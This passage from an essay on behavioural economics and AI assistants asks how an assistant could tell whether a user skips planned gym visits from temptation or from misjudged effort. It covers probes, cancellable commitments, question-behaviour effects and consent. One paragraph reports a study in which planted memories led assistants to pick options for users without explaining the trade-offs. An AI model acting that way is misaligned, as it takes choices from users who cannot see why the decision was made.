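The nearer gym lowers the effort to 6 for tempted Ana, who then goes despite her temptation. It lowers the effort to 9 for mistaken Ana, who now has good reason to go. If the nearer gym costs no more, the assistant can suggest it without learning anything about her willpower. The cancellable forfeit needs an outside measure of effort, such as the hours Ana worked that day, because tempted Ana might persuade herself on Friday that the effort would be 11.

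Cofone draws a similar contrast for privacy law. People who give away personal data because of temptation need cooling-off periods and ways to commit themselves, while those who do so because they cannot judge the risk need clearer information and the chance to reverse their decision. A right to have data deleted could help both groups, which is a reason to favour it when the cause is in doubt.

### Six ways to find out more

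The evidence from experiments suggests a set of probes that an assistant could use with one person over several weeks.

| What the assistant does | If Ana is mistaken | If Ana is tempted | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks on Monday how hard Friday will be, and separately whether she will go | Friday is harder than she said | Friday is as hard as she said | An unusual week |
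| Asks on what share of Fridays she would like to go, given the effort each time | The same share as she predicts | A larger share than she predicts, if she is aware | She says what she thinks she ought to want |
| Shows her how hard her past visits were | She drops the plan | She keeps the plan and still skips | She defers to the assistant |
| Offers a place two hours later on Friday evening | She declines | She accepts | She has had time to think, or expects to feel rested |
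| Offers, for a small price, a forfeit she can cancel until Thursday night | She refuses | She accepts, if she is aware | She expects to misjudge the effort, or takes the offer as advice |
| Asks on Saturday whether she would go next Friday, and states the effort | No | Yes | She forgets how unpleasant exercise is when she is tired |

The assistant can check Ana's answer to the Monday question more easily if it asks about something it can look up later. "When will you finish work on Friday?" is better than "How tiring will Friday be?" because the diary will contain the answer. If Ana gives in to temptation and blames her circumstances, the assistant can also check her explanation against the diary.

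No single probe is conclusive, but because the probes have different weaknesses, using several gives stronger evidence than repeating one. For example, an unusual week could explain why Friday was harder than Ana predicted, but not why she turned down a place two hours later and then said on Saturday that she would not go next week either if it took that much effort.

#### Separating delay from time to think

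A short delay makes the effort less immediate and also gives Ana time to think. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) found that time to think can change choices even when the effort is still immediate.

In one experiment, 122 online workers divided tedious tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them in total. Some workers chose as soon as they learned the terms. Others learned the terms, waited an hour and then made the same choice, with the first work period about to begin. Those who waited assigned 17 percent more tasks to the first period. They put all the tasks there in 73 percent of their choices, compared with 46 percent for those who chose at once.

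Two more groups helped explain the difference. One chose as soon as they learned the terms, but for work that would start an hour later, which had only 40 percent of the effect of waiting after learning the terms. The other waited an hour before learning the terms, which made almost no difference. Present bias therefore cannot explain the result, because delaying the work had less effect than giving people time to think about a choice they already knew. Imas and colleagues suggest that people judge consequences more accurately when they have time to picture them.

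They found a similar effect at a grocery store in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers received a coupon for one bag of flour, and the coupon's value rose by one bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When customers could use the coupon on the day they got it, 25 percent redeemed it at the first opportunity, compared with 9 percent when they had to wait a day.

So if Ana refuses to go on a visit right away but accepts one set for two hours later, she may have refused because she was tempted, or because she judged the visit too hastily. The assistant could test which explanation fits on two Fridays. On one, it asks her at six o'clock to decide at once about a visit at eight. On the other, it describes the visit at six and asks her at eight whether she will go right away. The visit is at the same hour both times, so she should be about equally tired. If she says yes only when she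 decides two hours ahead, temptation is the better explanation. If she is just as likely to say yes after two hours to think, she probably needed to weigh the visit more carefully.

#### A commitment she can undo

The forfeit in the table applies only if Ana cancels after Thursday night, because the date of a cancellation helps show the reason for it. Someone who cancels on Wednesday has probably learned something, since temptation has not yet begun. Being able to cancel also limits the harm if Ana finds out in time that the visit is a bad idea. The forfeit would still apply to Mistaken Ana, who discovers the effort only on Friday, so the assistant should keep it small.

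People already use softer commitments on their phones. *Wellspent*, an app for limiting social media, lets users choose an interval, such as ten minutes on Instagram, after which a reminder fills the screen. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports a randomised trial in which the app reduced social media use by about 29 minutes a day.

This does not show that the users had been tempted. The reminder interrupts them, which may help them resist, but it also tells them that ten minutes have passed, which they may not have realised. An assistant could test the two effects separately by showing only the time on some days and adding only a pause on others. If the time alone makes a person stop, a good explanation is that they had misjudged how long they had been scrolling.

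### How asking changes the answer

Asking Ana on Monday whether she will go on Friday may make her more likely to go. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests of the effect and found that asking people about a behaviour increased it by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. In one study, 26 percent of students asked about their intentions to exercise reported exercising two months later, compared with 14 percent of the others. The effect was larger for behaviour that is easy and socially desirable. Researchers have proposed several explanations, such as that a question brings people's attitudes to mind or makes them uncomfortable about failing to do what they predicted, but the review found little support for any of them.

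The true effect is probably much smaller. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, point out that Wood and colleagues included studies that had not assigned people at random. Wood and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.29 for health behaviour, but a review of only randomised trials by Rodrigues's group found 0.09. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) added newer trials, and the estimate fell to 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, it was −0.02, which is consistent with no effect.

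The estimate for physical activity was higher, at 0.21, but it comes from five fairly small studies, all from the older review. For something people do half the time, an effect of 0.21 would raise the rate to about 59 percent, and an effect of 0.06 to about 53 percent.

Even a small effect of asking could mislead the assistant. If Ana is tempted to skip the gym on Friday but goes because of a question the assistant asked on Monday, the assistant sees her keep her plan and has less reason to suspect temptation. It can check for this by asking only in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how often she goes with and without the question. Showing people their records can also change what they do. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* reports that people walk more when they wear a pedometer, particularly if they can read the step count, and that questionnaires about the consequences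 of illness can make people more anxious.

How the assistant presents the facts can also influence Ana. If the assistant shows her only her four hardest Fridays, she may drop a plan that was worth keeping. Even with a fair selection, she may change her plan because she thinks the assistant wants her to. The assistant should therefore show the whole record and leave the conclusion to her. Breig and colleagues worded their feedback to students neutrally for a similar reason.

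An offer of commitment carries a stronger suggestion. "Would you like to put some money on it?" implies that Ana is likely to fail for lack of willpower. If she has only misjudged her Fridays, she may start to believe she is weak-willed. One remedy is to let her choose between a forfeit, a look at her past visits and no help, all in the same message. This does not favour either diagnosis, and her choice is evidence of which one is right, although a naive person may not know which kind of help she needs.

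### Consent and manipulation

The most informative experiments would vary the help without telling Ana. For example, the assistant could show her the record of past visits in some weeks and withhold it in others. But if she is mistaken, she would make useless plans in the weeks without the record, and she could not object to an experiment she did not know about. Giving her a false figure for the effort would also be an informative test, but it would create the kind of error the assistant is supposed to correct.

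The best argument for secrecy is that people behave differently when they know someone is testing them. This justifies not telling Ana which weeks are which, but not hiding the experiment from her. She can agree to a month in which the assistant varies its questions at random, see the results at the end, and stop whenever she likes. The comparison remains mostly valid, and she bears only risks she has accepted.

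In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that asking people what they want is already an intervention, because people partly form their preferences while answering. For instance, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Kanwal and Tran want developers to limit how AI systems shape preferences, so that the influence is not manipulative and people would endorse it on reflection.

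That standard is hard to apply to Ana, because she may endorse different things on Monday and on Friday. If she agrees on Monday to let the assistant pressure her on Friday, acting on that agreement favours her Monday judgement, but the assistant is still trying to find out whether that judgement is the better one. Permission to ask questions is less of a problem. It would be sensible for the assistant to get the two permissions separately, and to apply pressure only if Ana still wants it after seeing how hard her Fridays are.

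A diagnosis is also useful to people who want to sell her things. A gym that knew she was tempted and naive could sell her a monthly contract like the ones health-club members overpaid for in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study, so an assistant that earns commission from gyms should not run these tests.

What the assistant stores can also affect whether it decides for the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with language-model assistants in 20 situations where the choice depends on the user's values. With neutral memories, 0 to 3 percent of answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. Assistants did this more often when their memory contained cues that the user liked brief answers, and most often when researchers had planted a preference in it. Memories of only personality traits had little effect. Users could not see why the assistant had made the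 choice, because the reason was in its memory.

A stored note that Ana "wants to be held to her plans" could have the same effect long after it stopped being true. It would be safer to keep dated observations, such as what she predicted, what happened and what she said afterwards, and to let her correct them. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for household assistants, suggests that they explain advice by citing what they have observed instead of giving a confidence percentage. It also suggests letting users limit the number of questions, and warns that more questions will not help when a person has no settled preference. Ana may have no settled preference on some Fridays, when going and staying at home are about equally good for her.

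### What researchers have built

Some of the evidence an assistant needs does not require questions, if it watches the right choices. Laidlaw and Russell worked out which choices reveal most in 2021, before language-model assistants were common. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, they consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor treats whenever

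probability of a heart attack ≥ c

where c is the cost of treating someone unnecessarily and 1 − c is the cost of missing a heart attack. A doctor who starts treating at 25 percent therefore considers a missed heart attack three times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If tests always gave a certain answer, all doctors would make the same decisions and an observer would learn nothing about c. The more cases fall close to the doctor's threshold, the fewer decisions the observer needs.

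By the same logic, an assistant should concentrate on the Fridays when a visit takes between 7 and 10, because temptation changes Ana's choice only then. But the basic method assumes that the doctor's probabilities are correct. A doctor who thinks a 15 percent risk is 25 percent would seem to consider a missed heart attack almost six times as bad as unnecessary treatment, instead of three times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell extend their results to some doctors who ignore part of the evidence, but they do not consider temptation.

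Several recent systems choose questions by expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues' system won 20 Questions 37.4 percentage points more often, on average, than the same language models simply told to play, and it also improved film recommendations. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) includes a shopping assistant that used the method to find the product a customer wanted. *CA-BED* (2026) plans questions over several turns of a conversation, as an assistant would need to do to cover effort first and then commitment.

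The system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also weighs how useful the answer would be. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, it often calculated that asking was not worthwhile. That suggests an assistant could sometimes try a mild form of help with Ana and let her reject it. However, language models played the users in these tests, and they could state their preferences accurately and correct the assistant when it was wrong. A naive person facing temptation would sincerely give the wrong answer about whether she will go.

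*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined users' false beliefs in real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. It judged about 47 percent of the users' instructions to be incomplete or wrong, and the assistants noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1 percent of those cases. In a typical example, a user sees an error message, thinks a software package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it, but the program is running in the wrong environment.

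They then built 390 scenarios in which a request rests on a false belief, and tested six language models. Most did better when instructed to work out what the user believed before proposing a solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved by an average of 13 points. When asked only for a solution, the models had not used what they could infer about the user. But every scenario contains a false belief, so an assistant trained on them might learn to look for one whenever a plan fails. If Ana were tempted rather than mistaken, it would keep telling her things she already knows.

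*MindHelper* (2026) tests when a robot should correct a false belief. In one example, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot says nothing until he fails to find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. Waiting avoids needless interruptions, but it would not work well for Ana, because by the time her belief causes trouble on Friday, she will already have learned that it is wrong. She needs to know on Monday. Zhu and colleagues' assistant for forgetful walkers is closer to what she needs because it adapts its help to a weakness it infers, but the only weakness it considers is forgetting.

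None of these systems has been tested on telling temptation from mistaken belief. Their methods for choosing questions could be used for this, since a list of hypotheses can include any cause, but the methods also require the probability that a tempted or a mistaken person would give each answer. A language model can supply these probabilities, as it does in the existing systems, but nobody has checked them against people whose reasons are known.

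Researchers could create such people in an experiment. They could let some participants practise on an easy sample of a tedious task, so that they underestimate the work, and give others accurate practice but have them decide just before they start. The assistant would not be told who was in which group and would have to infer it from their answers and choices. Some participants would be both tempted and mistaken, but the assistant's diagnoses should still differ between the groups.
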